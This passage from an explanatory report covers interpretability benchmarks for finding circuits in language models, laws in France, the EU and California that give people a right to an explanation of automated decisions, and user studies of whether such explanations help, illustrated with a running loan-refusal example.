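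Researchers calculate f for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and combine the results into two measures. CPR increases with f, so it suits people who want a circuit that does the task well. CMD measures how far f is from 1, so it is better for explanation, where the aim is to learn what the whole model does, including what it does badly.

Attribution patching combined with integrated gradients usually did best among the benchmark's own entries. This method averages the slope along a path between two runs instead of measuring it at one point. In the earlier loan example, where plain attribution patching estimated 24 points, it would have given the correct 32.

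Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark later the same year. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team discarded connections whose effect was positive in some samples of the data and negative in others. These are some of the CMD scores, where 0 is best:

| Task and model | Random choice | Attribution patching | With integrated gradients | Unstable connections discarded |
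|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Colour questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | – |

The easiest tasks leave hardly any room for improvement, and the newer method did much worse on the colour questions. A team that averaged several methods got the best CPR score, 2.43, for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentences. The team's circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the whole model does, so they are poor descriptions of the model. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, since the best method depends on the measure.

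The second part of the benchmark uses the swapping test, including on the example of the carried 1. Distributed alignment search, the best of the original methods, learns which directions in a vector hold a given variable. Averaged across layers, its predictions for Llama were right 94% of the time for the answer to a colour question and 54% of the time for the carried 1, with 65% at the best layer for the carried 1. Perhaps the models don't compute a carry in one place. Lindsey and colleagues found no carrying in Claude 3.5 Haiku either, though the benchmark doesn't include that model. Selecting features from a sparse autoencoder worked no better on average than selecting the model's own neurons.

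In the competition, one team improved on distributed alignment search by allowing curved functions instead of straight directions. This raised the average for a city's country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that functions this flexible can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't contain, because the function itself may have learned it. A simpler version did about equally well, which makes the more flexible one harder to justify.

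Both parts of the benchmark test whether a method finds the right place, but not whether people then correctly describe what each component does there. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a benchmark for such descriptions, built on InterpBench, a set of small models whose internal steps researchers determined in advance.

### Can the score prefer the worse circuit?

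Testing a circuit has the same problem as deletion, but inside the model. The test replaces everything around the circuit, so the components that remain receive inputs they would never get in normal use. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They scored pairs of equal-sized circuits on how closely each matched the model's output probabilities. They then tested each circuit on new prompts, in most tasks by counting how often it gave the same answer as the model.

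Among circuits that four automated methods found for four language tasks, the one with the better score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The error rate depended heavily on the replacement values. One task is to complete a range of years, and a circuit's answer counts as correct if the second year is later than the first. When Geng and colleagues compared altered versions of a known circuit for this task, the version with the better score did worse in 4.4% of pairs with replacement values from other prompts and in 53.4% with zeros. In the misranked pairs with zeros, the version with the better score completed the range correctly about 26 percentage points less often than the other. When the researchers restored some of the model's normal signals in 100 selected misranked pairs, the ranking reversed in 96.

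The second measure has some of the same problem, because it also replaces everything outside the circuit, though with values from other prompts. Some conflict between the measures is harmless, since a tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer that was nearly a tie, but the figures for zeros are too large for near-ties to explain. The benchmark avoids zeros, but a difference between 0.02 and 0.03 on it is still too small to show that one circuit is the better explanation.

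### Many explanations of one small network

Even perfect scores may not determine which explanation is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps such as "and" and "or", and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit, 45,543 in all. One reading might be "A or B, but not both", and another "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same result for every input but describe different steps.

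They also worked in the reverse order, picking two possible procedures for XOR and then searching the network for places where swapping values had exactly the predicted effect. They found 159 such places, with perfect matches for both procedures. Two incompatible explanations can therefore both pass the swapping test perfectly.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and many of the circuits presumably overlap. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at a larger scale but argue that someone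 would have to show why.

The usual, pragmatic reply is that an explanation is useful if it correctly predicts what a model will do and how to change it, even if another explanation does this equally well. Physicists work with two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and engineers can still rely on those predictions to build safe bridges. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics showed that an intervention can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use and so give a false picture of how it works. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that its explanations still allowed people to predict and control the model.

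The reply seems right for anyone who only wants to predict or steer the model within the range the tests covered. It is weaker for someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because another circuit may take over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. It also doesn't help someone who wants to say what caused the model's behaviour when an explanation naming a different cause passes the same tests. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring reasons for leaving components out, or several different tests of the same explanation.

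### What to ask of a published explanation

Most readers can't repeat these experiments, but they can look for the answers to some questions:

- Which output does the explanation cover, and what did the researchers compare it with?
- What did they put in place of the things they removed? Zeros and blanks deserve more suspicion than values from real cases.
- Did they test the explanation in a different way from how they built it? A method based on deletion will usually do well on deletion tests.
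- What result would have shown that it was wrong? A prediction about new inputs is worth more than a picture that looks sensible.
- How did a random or very simple explanation score on the same test? An edge detector would have embarrassed several image methods much earlier.
- How many cases did they try, and how many of those did they publish? Lindsey and colleagues gave their own success rate, but many papers show only successes.
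- Would another training run, method or circuit of the same quality lead to a different explanation?
- Who controlled the model during the test? If it was the lender, an auditor should check that the explained model is the one that made the decisions.

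## What does the law require organisations to explain?

The refused applicant can't run such checks herself because she has no access to the lender's model or records. What she learns about her score depends largely on what the law requires the lender to tell her.

One of the most exact legal lists comes from France. The French prime minister's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) covers decisions that public authorities make about a particular person on the basis of an algorithm. On request, the authority must supply four kinds of information in a form the person can understand. The decree doesn't bind a private lender, but if a public loan fund had used the loan model, its answer might look like this:

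| What the decree requires | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| How far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision | The fund refuses everyone who scores below 50, and she scored 48 |
| The data processed and their sources | A yearly salary of 36,000 euros from her form, two debts from a credit agency's file, and a payment 31 days late from her payment history |
| The parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, as applied to the person's situation | 30 points for income, −10 for debts and −12 for a missed payment at her income |
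| The operations performed | Converting the salary, applying the 30-day rule, calculating the score and comparing it with 50 |

The last three items nearly match the division into input, weighting and processing. The first adds the step from the model's output to the decision, which is part of the system around the model.

In legal texts, "parameter" usually means a factor such as income, not a number fixed by training. The words about the person's situation matter more, because they seem to require the fund to tell her how much each factor contributed in her own case. Without them, the fund could reply that income counts 10 points per thousand euros, which is wrong for someone who has missed a payment. But the decree doesn't name a reference input or a rule for dividing joint points, so two authorities could use the same model, give different figures and both comply.

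Every such decision must also carry a notice, because people can't ask about an algorithm they have never heard of. The notice states what the algorithm is for and that the person may ask for its rules. According to data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite*, a guide for French authorities, an Excel file and a paper scoring grid both count as algorithms. The notice is compulsory even if an official makes the final decision. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without it has been void. Exceptions cover secrets protected by law, for example in national defence or the detection of offences. If the authority doesn't answer a request within a month, that counts as a refusal, and the person can turn to CADA, the national commission on access to administrative documents.

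### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Private companies in the EU must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is less exact. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

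The company had given CK a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company gave her no further information. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the company had already done its duty. She then took the matter to Vienna's administrative court.

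That court saw clear signs that the company's information was contrary to the facts. The score disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not afford 10 euros a month. If the information was wrong, the explanation was unfaithful, because it described a different calculation from the one used to refuse her the contract.

"Equal weighting" would have been a poor explanation even if it had been true. Suppose a model gives monthly income, measured in thousands of euros, a parameter of 5 and the number of debts a parameter of −5. For someone who earns 3,000 euros and has two debts, income adds 15 points and debts subtract 10. If income were measured in euros, the same parameter would add 15,000 points. Parameters of equal size therefore don't mean that two factors counted equally, and a customer who doesn't know the scales can learn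 almost nothing from "equal weighting".

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that the company had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

In the loan case, the last item would have revealed the 30-day rule. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

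### Why neither a formula nor every step will do

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether CK was entitled to this kind of information. The judges began with the wording of the GDPR, which varies between languages. The English version has "meaningful", while the Dutch and Portuguese versions have words closer to "useful" and the Romanian one has "relevant". The judges decided that these meanings complement each other. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The Court used both terms in holding that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result.

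The judges then considered what the right is for. The GDPR allows people to give their view on an automated decision and to contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. A company therefore doesn't meet its duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

This seems right even for a small model. The loan formula fits on one line, but the refused applicant would need some algebra to work out what would have got her the loan. A full list of steps would bury the one that mattered most to her, the 30-day rule, among unit conversions. For a neural network, the formula and the list of steps would both be far too long to follow. The Court added that complexity doesn't release a company from its duty, so a lender that replaces the formula with a neural network still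 owes applicants an explanation.

The explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used. For a credit assessment like CK's, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This amounts to a counterfactual explanation, such as "With one debt instead of two, we would have approved your loan."

The Court left the Vienna judges to decide whether such a statement would be enough for CK, so companies can't assume that it always is. The Court also didn't say which changes a company has to mention. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, which she can't undo, without mentioning that paying off one debt would also have been enough. Unless a company tests how well customers understand an explanation, it would also have difficulty showing that they find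 it intelligible.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the real assessment of CK differed from the result of "equal weighting", the company has to explain the difference and how it reached the real result. The Court treated two related matters separately. CK can demand a copy of the real credit profile, because a profile the company produced about her is also her personal data. Her right to check that her data are correct comes from a different part of the same GDPR article. Likewise, the refused applicant would have one right to see that the lender had recorded two debts, and another to learn how those debts affected her score.

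### Who gets to see a trade secret?

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law doesn't permit such a general rule, because the interests have to be weighed in each case, and the result should not be that the person learns nothing. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

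The expert's list of scores shows why companies worry about disclosure. Anyone who knew the form of the loan formula could work out its four parameters from the data and scores of four suitable applicants. A year of cases would reveal the whole model to a competitor and other people's private information to CK. A counterfactual reveals much less, although a competitor who collected enough could also start to reconstruct a simple model.

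The Court's solution protects the company, but CK must rely on others to check whether the explanation is true. She may never see the evidence, and the judge who does will probably need an expert. If the model is a neural network, that expert would have only the imperfect tests that researchers use.

The February 2025 judgment didn't end the case either. The case went back to Vienna, more than five years after the first court had ruled in CK's favour.

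### What Californians will be able to ask

California has new rules for "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT). Businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), an announcement from the state's privacy agency. National Law Review's *California's ADMT Regulations* (2026) lists lending, housing, education, employment and health care among the areas covered. The rules generally apply to for-profit businesses with yearly revenue above $25 million, and to those that trade in personal data on a large scale.

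A business has to give notice before it uses the technology. Consumers can usually opt out, though there are exceptions, for instance where they can already appeal to a human. They can also ask for an explanation afterward. As National Law Review summarises the rules, the business must then state in plain language:

- the specific purpose for which it used the technology on this consumer
- enough about the logic for her to understand how the technology turned her data into an output about her
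- the outcome, including how the business used the output.

It has to confirm the request within 10 business days and answer within 45 days, which it can extend by another 45.

The second item is close to the European judgment, since both concern the person's own data and result. Neither expressly requires a number for each factor. In an earlier fact sheet on the draft rules, the CPPA said the notice would cover the key factors that affect the output. Without their weighting, though, the refused applicant would learn only that the key factors were income, debts and a missed payment.

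The business also keeps a fuller explanation in its own files. CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, require a business to carry out a risk assessment before it starts using such technology for significant decisions. The assessment must set out the logic with its assumptions and limitations, the output, and how the business will use that output. If the business buys technology that was trained on personal information, the supplier must provide any facts it has that are necessary for the assessment. This should help when each company holds only part of the knowledge needed for an explanation. The business must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, meaning one that increases the risks to consumers' privacy or weakens the safeguards. It must also send the agency a summary, with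 the first due by April 2028.

### When a person signs the decision

The California rules apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that the business decides without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

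An employee of the lender who signs every refusal without opening the file doesn't meet this definition. An employee does meet it if they study the file, know that the score of 48 already includes a deduction for the missed payment, and can overrule the model. The applicant then has no right to an explanation under these rules. This is a little odd, because she loses that right in exactly the case where an employee could explain the score to her.

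An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions. CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarises public comments and the agency's replies, records strong objections to the narrower version. Critics argued that businesses could escape the rules with minimal human involvement, as some had done with New York City's law on hiring algorithms, and that people tend to rely too much on automated results. One proposal called for reviewers to have enough time and resources, and to study a thorough description of the technology's logic from its developer.

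The agency didn't adopt the proposal. It replied that analysing an output already includes spending the necessary time on it, and that a business can't declare itself exempt. Businesses, for their part, complained that the definition was too vague and too broad. The critics' worry seems justified, because a customer can't see how long an employee looked at her file, and only an investigation could show whether the review was real.

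French law avoids much of this problem on paper, because its duties also apply when an algorithm is only part of the basis for a decision. It also treats simple tools more strictly. If the lender ran the loan formula in a spreadsheet and an employee seriously reviewed each result, the California rules wouldn't apply, but a French public authority doing the same would still have to give the notice and, on request, the four kinds of information.

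### The AI Act and recommender systems

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the companies that develop these systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 86 gives people a right to obtain from those organisations a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

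If both articles work as intended, the developer explains the system to the lender and the lender explains the decision to the applicant. The system's role corresponds to the first item on the French list. "Main elements of the decision" is vaguer than the other three items on that list, and the article doesn't mention weighting.

Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, thought it was much too early to study Article 86 seriously. It probably still is, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028.

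The EU's rules for recommender systems, which select the posts, videos or products that people see online, do cover weighting. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, along with the reasons for their relative importance. "Parameter" again means a factor, such as what a user has watched before. This explanation is global, meaning it is the same for every user. A platform can comply by stating that viewing history matters more than location, even though this doesn't tell a user why she was shown a particular video. The French decree, by contrast, expressly requires disclosure of the weighting in one person's case.

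### Fourteen requests and one disclosure

Rights to an explanation help only if organisations respond when people use them. In 2023, Ducros and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists at the University of Paris-Est Créteil, tested whether they do. They chose 14 algorithms used by public bodies and companies, ranging from one in a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud. For each algorithm, they used one or more of three rights: to its logic under data protection law, to its rules and main characteristics under the law behind the 2017 decree, and to its source code, the text of the program.

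They received only six substantive replies, five of them refusals. Only Pôle emploi, the public employment agency, disclosed anything. It sent the source code of a program that decides which emails from jobseekers get priority. Source code is useful to a programmer, but by the Court of Justice's standard it wouldn't be an explanation for most jobseekers.

Fourteen requests are too few to estimate how often organisations comply, and the researchers picked the algorithms for variety. They also tried to study the question on a larger scale, but CADA, the commission that people must approach before they can sue over source code, couldn't provide a full set of its opinions because it had no adequate way of removing names from them. After one of the researchers complained to CADA about this, it set a one-year deadline for releasing the older opinions and missed it.

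### What French judges made of the law

The researchers instead examined the published decisions of France's administrative courts. They found 163 decisions between June 2022 and August 2024 that dealt with the article behind the decree, all but two of which concerned social benefits. Typically, a family benefits office had demanded repayment, and the claimant suspected that an algorithm had picked her out for a check by giving her a high risk score. She argued that the demand was illegal because it lacked the compulsory notice about the algorithm.

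The courts in the collection rejected this argument every time but once. In December 2022, the court in Cergy-Pontoise found that leaving out the notice made a demand for repayment of housing benefit unlawful.

The judges' main reason was that the algorithm had only selected the person for a check. An official then examined the file and decided that she owed money, so the judges didn't consider the algorithm the basis of the decision. Ducros and colleagues object that this treats a single process as two, since the demand for money depended on the check, which wouldn't have happened without the score.

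Both sides are partly right, because they are explaining different things. If the official found income that the claimant hadn't declared, that income explains why she owes the money, and her risk score doesn't change the amount. But the income doesn't explain why the office checked her and not her neighbour. If the score is biased against certain groups, they will face more checks and more demands, even if every demand is correct. Under the courts' reasoning, nobody has a duty to explain why a person was chosen for a check.

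Some of the other reasons are harder to defend. Five decisions faulted the claimant for failing to prove that an algorithm had been involved, although the missing notice should have told her this. French courts don't normally require one party to produce evidence that only the other can have. Another 37 decisions treated the notice as a formality whose absence doesn't make a decision illegal. Yet the French Senate had added the notice in 2016, against the government's wishes, because the right to ask about an algorithm would otherwise have no practical effect.

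The courts also disagree about what the law covers. Eight decisions suggest that it applies only if an algorithm was the sole basis of a decision, while five, including one by France's highest administrative court, hold that a partial basis is enough. Part of the confusion dates from 2018. The Senate wanted to state expressly that a decision without the notice is void, but the government put that sanction into a different law, which covers only fully automated decisions.

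The 163 decisions are a narrow sample. The same lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimant in 90% of them. He specialises in social benefits but trained in internet law, which is largely why the argument appears in this field and hardly anywhere else. Only one decision concerned a refusal to hand over documents, so the sample shows how courts treat a missing notice, not how authorities answer requests. Claimants almost never took their cases further, which Ducros and colleagues attribute to discouragement and the difficulty of getting legal aid for the highest court.

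The European Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, might help future claimants. The Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though a bank decides afterward whether to lend. France's official ombudsman has suggested applying the same reasoning to the benefit scores. Ducros and colleagues are more cautious, because the Court treated the score as a separate decision from the bank's refusal. They suggest that claimants might do better to challenge their selection for a check directly, rather than challenging only the demand for money that follows.

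## Do people understand explanations and act on them?

A court can order a lender to explain in understandable terms why it refused credit, but only studies with people can show whether they understand the explanation. These studies measure four outcomes, and an explanation may improve one without improving the others.

| Outcome | In the loan case | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | An applicant can work out roughly what score she would get | They compare people's guesses with the model's outputs |
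| Noticing errors | An employee sees that a yearly salary of 36 euros must be a mistake | They check whether people depart from an output that is wrong |
| Trusting the model to the right degree | The employee follows good scores and overrules bad ones | They compare how closely people follow good and bad outputs |
| Knowing what to do next | The applicant pays off a debt and applies again | They record what people do, or what people say they would do |

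### Guessing apartment prices with a model's help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two features and others one with eight. Some saw the formula and others only its predictions. In dollars, the shorter formula was

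price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

Both models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. Judging by the test statistics, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other groups, which is a large effect. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than those who saw no formula.

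Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it better. On ten ordinary apartments, people shown the short formula departed from the model's predictions about as much as people given the hidden eight-feature model. On average, both groups would have done better by following the model exactly. The researchers had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

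The most surprising result was that people who saw the formula corrected one of its pricing errors less than people who didn't. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced at about 1.5 million dollars because it adds 350,000 for every bathroom. Anyone who read the formula could see why this was too high. The gap between the groups was small, at roughly 37,000 dollars or 0.19 standard deviations, but it reappeared, at 0.34 standard deviations, when 750 new participants did the task with typical American prices.

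The short formula priced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms at 1.19 million dollars, though it had sold for 649,000. Seeing a formula didn't significantly change how far people departed from the prediction. It did make their own estimates less accurate, and the most accurate estimates came from people who had no model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the gap in noticing errors disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't, by about 0.36 standard deviations. With the warning, the gap disappeared for one odd apartment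 and shrank to about 0.16 for an even odder one, a difference that could be due to chance. These results fit the distraction explanation but don't prove it, because a warning would help anyone who had overlooked the bathrooms, whatever the reason.

A lender could use both remedies. Its employees could read an application before they see the score, and software could flag any income far outside the range of past applicants.

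The experiments also show why researchers shouldn't measure trust only by asking people about it. In the first experiment, people with the short visible formula reported more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence wasn't significant in the second experiment. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" also made no significant difference to how closely people followed it.

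The participants were members of the public using one kind of model, and experienced loan officers might react differently. The researchers could design the trick apartments because they saw from the readable formula that the model overvalued bathrooms. A formula may therefore help someone checking the model, even if it distracts someone judging one case after another.

### Rules or factor weightings?

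Earlier studies disagreed on whether people understand rules or linear formulas better. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the two as explanations of small neural networks that classified wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or not. Each explanation was a simpler model that imitated the network. Some participants got a decision tree, some the weights of a linear model, and some a mixture of both. These simpler models agreed with the network in 90% of the cases shown.

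The main study had 340 participants. They first predicted the network's answer 40 times, then tried 40 times to change one attribute so that the answer would flip. The explanation was visible in some trials, and in others they had to remember it. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed questions about how to read the screen and the explanations. The results therefore apply to people who could already read the explanations, which many members of the public apparently can't do.

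With the tree visible, people predicted the network's output correctly in 78.7% of mushroom trials and 74.8% of wine trials. From memory, they were right in only 63.9% of trials on both, when guessing would give 50%. People who had learned the weightings did about as well from memory as with the explanation visible. On wine, they scored 72.3% from memory, clearly better than the tree group. On mushrooms, they scored only 65.6% even with the weightings visible. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think this is because the mushroom data had more relationships that a linear formula can't represent, and because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

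Flipping the answer was harder. On wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with weightings and 26.8% with rules, while on mushrooms the type of explanation made no significant difference. This task is the closest to the refused applicant's situation, since she wants to know what to change. The explanations probably caused some of the failures, because an imitation can put the dividing line between two answers in a different place than the network does. If a refusal letter suggests a change, the lender should test that change on the real model.

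More detailed explanations, with six factors instead of three or a tree with three levels instead of two, made no significant difference. The study had no group without an explanation, and participants saw the network's real answer after each prediction. The study therefore can't show how much they learned from the explanations and how much from this feedback.

To find out how people reason, the researchers had earlier asked 24 students to think aloud. When shown weightings, some students did rough sums, while others only looked at which attributes were high and whether those counted for or against an answer. When shown rules, they followed the branches of the tree. To flip an answer, some worked backwards. In the loan case, that would mean noticing that the applicant is two points short and that each debt subtracts five, so having one less debt would be enough. Others repeated a change they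 had made before, whether or not it suited the new case.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into CoXAM, a computer simulation of a user with limited memory. It chooses a strategy by weighing accuracy against effort:

value = chance of being right − γ × time

γ is how much accuracy the user would give up to save a second. Suppose doing sums is right 75% of the time and takes 11 seconds, while following a tree is right 74% of the time and takes 9. If γ is one percentage point, the sums score 75 − 11 = 64 and the tree scores 74 − 9 = 65, so the user follows the tree although it is slightly less accurate.

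The simulation's average accuracy correlated strongly with that of real participants when the task was to predict answers (0.91) and less strongly when it was to flip them (0.72). But the researchers had fitted the simulation to the same people's responses, so this doesn't show that it can predict how people will react to a new explanation. When rules were used to explain answers about mushrooms, a plain decision tree described people's predictions slightly better than CoXAM, once the comparison penalised CoXAM for its extra adjustable numbers. Developers might use such a simulation to discard bad designs early, but they would still need to test the rest on people.

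### What would doctors and teachers do with an explanation?

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers one that places students in courses. All of them looked at a mock screen and described what they would want to know and what they would do with the information. The researchers sorted the answers into 12 kinds of information and 60 kinds of action. These are some of the connections they found:

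| What people wanted to know | What they would do with it |
|---|---|
| How this patient's or student's data led to the output | Compare the output with their own knowledge, or discuss it with someone |
| Where the system's data came from | Decide whether to use the system |
| How the model works and how accurate it is | Judge its performance, or ask for help |
| What the output would be with different data | Change a decision, or ask for support |
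| What guidelines and research outside the system recommend | Check the output, or consult a colleague |

People most often mentioned the last kind of information, which isn't about the model. Doctors wanted medical guidelines and research papers next to the recommendation, and teachers wanted state standards and averages. An employee of the lender might likewise find the lending policy more useful than a longer explanation of the formula.

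Some participants saw little use in figures about the model unless they could act on them. One teacher supposed that 95% accuracy was good but wanted to know what happened to the other 5%, and whether those people could correct the mistake. Information about how to report a problem led to more actions outside the software than any other kind of information. Participants also wanted to know how long a reply would take, since a teacher who has to place students now can't wait a semester for a correction.

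The researchers counted 2,190 mental actions, 270 actions in the outside world and 200 in the software. Mental actions include choosing between options and understanding which data influenced an output. If understanding counts as an action, almost any explanation that people understand is "actionable", so the total of 2,190 is little evidence of whether explanations change decisions. The interviews also recorded only what people expected to do in an imagined situation. They are a good source of ideas for what to include, but those ideas still need testing in real work.

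### Six types of explanation

Employees, applicants and auditors need different information. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, part of guidance that the regulator wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes six types of explanation. For the loan, they might contain the following:

| Type | What the lender could explain |
|---|---|
| Rationale | She scored 48 and needed 50. With one debt fewer, she would have scored 53 |
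| Responsibility | Who developed and manages the model, and whom she can ask to review the decision |
| Data | Her salary came from her form, the two debts from a credit agency, and the late payment from her payment history |
| Fairness | How the lender checks for bias, and whether it treated her like similar applicants |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the scores are, and how the lender checks this |
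| Impact | How the lender considers and monitors the effects of its decisions on applicants and society |

Each type of explanation can cover how the organisation built and runs the system (the process) or what happened in one case (the outcome). An auditor of the lender would need the process in detail, including test results and records. An employee who talks to the applicant would need the rationale and data for the applicant's case, and a warning that the score already includes the missed payment. The applicant would benefit from a shorter version and the name of someone to contact.

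The same person may need different explanations for different purposes. The ICO notes that people use a rationale either to challenge a decision or to change their behaviour. The applicant needs to know about the 30-day rule to challenge the refusal, but if she wants to apply again, she needs to know that paying off one debt is enough.

According to the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?*, the best choice also depends on the field, the data, and the impact and urgency of the decision. These factors come from research with members of the public. Participants generally expected the same explanation from an AI system as from a human, according to ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions*. Asking people what they expect doesn't test whether they would understand a letter written this way. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's guidance, *Explaining decisions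 made with AI*, is under review because of a British data law passed in June 2025.

### What citizens asked for

The research company BritainThinks asked 32 British citizens what public bodies should disclose about their algorithms, and they put technical details last (*Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, 2021). Over four weeks of online tasks and discussions, the participants considered algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing, and helped design a standard for the information that public bodies should provide.

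Their solution had two levels. Where the risk or impact was high, public bodies should tell the people affected what the algorithm does, why they use it, and how to ask a question or find out more. The second level, which should be available on request, probably on a website, would repeat this information and add data privacy, the data sets, human oversight, risks, impact, commercial information and, at the end, technical details.

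Participants wanted all of this published, though they expected to read it only if they had a problem and relied on journalists and researchers to examine the details. BritainThinks therefore expected publication alone to have little effect on public knowledge or trust. Signs and letters would reach more people.

The group was small and chosen for variety, not to be representative. It also discussed algorithms in general, and its list has no separate entry for the reasons behind one person's result. Participants said they would look for more information if they had the kind of problem the refused applicant already has. A lender that copied the first level exactly would tell her what the model is for and whom to call, but not why she was refused.
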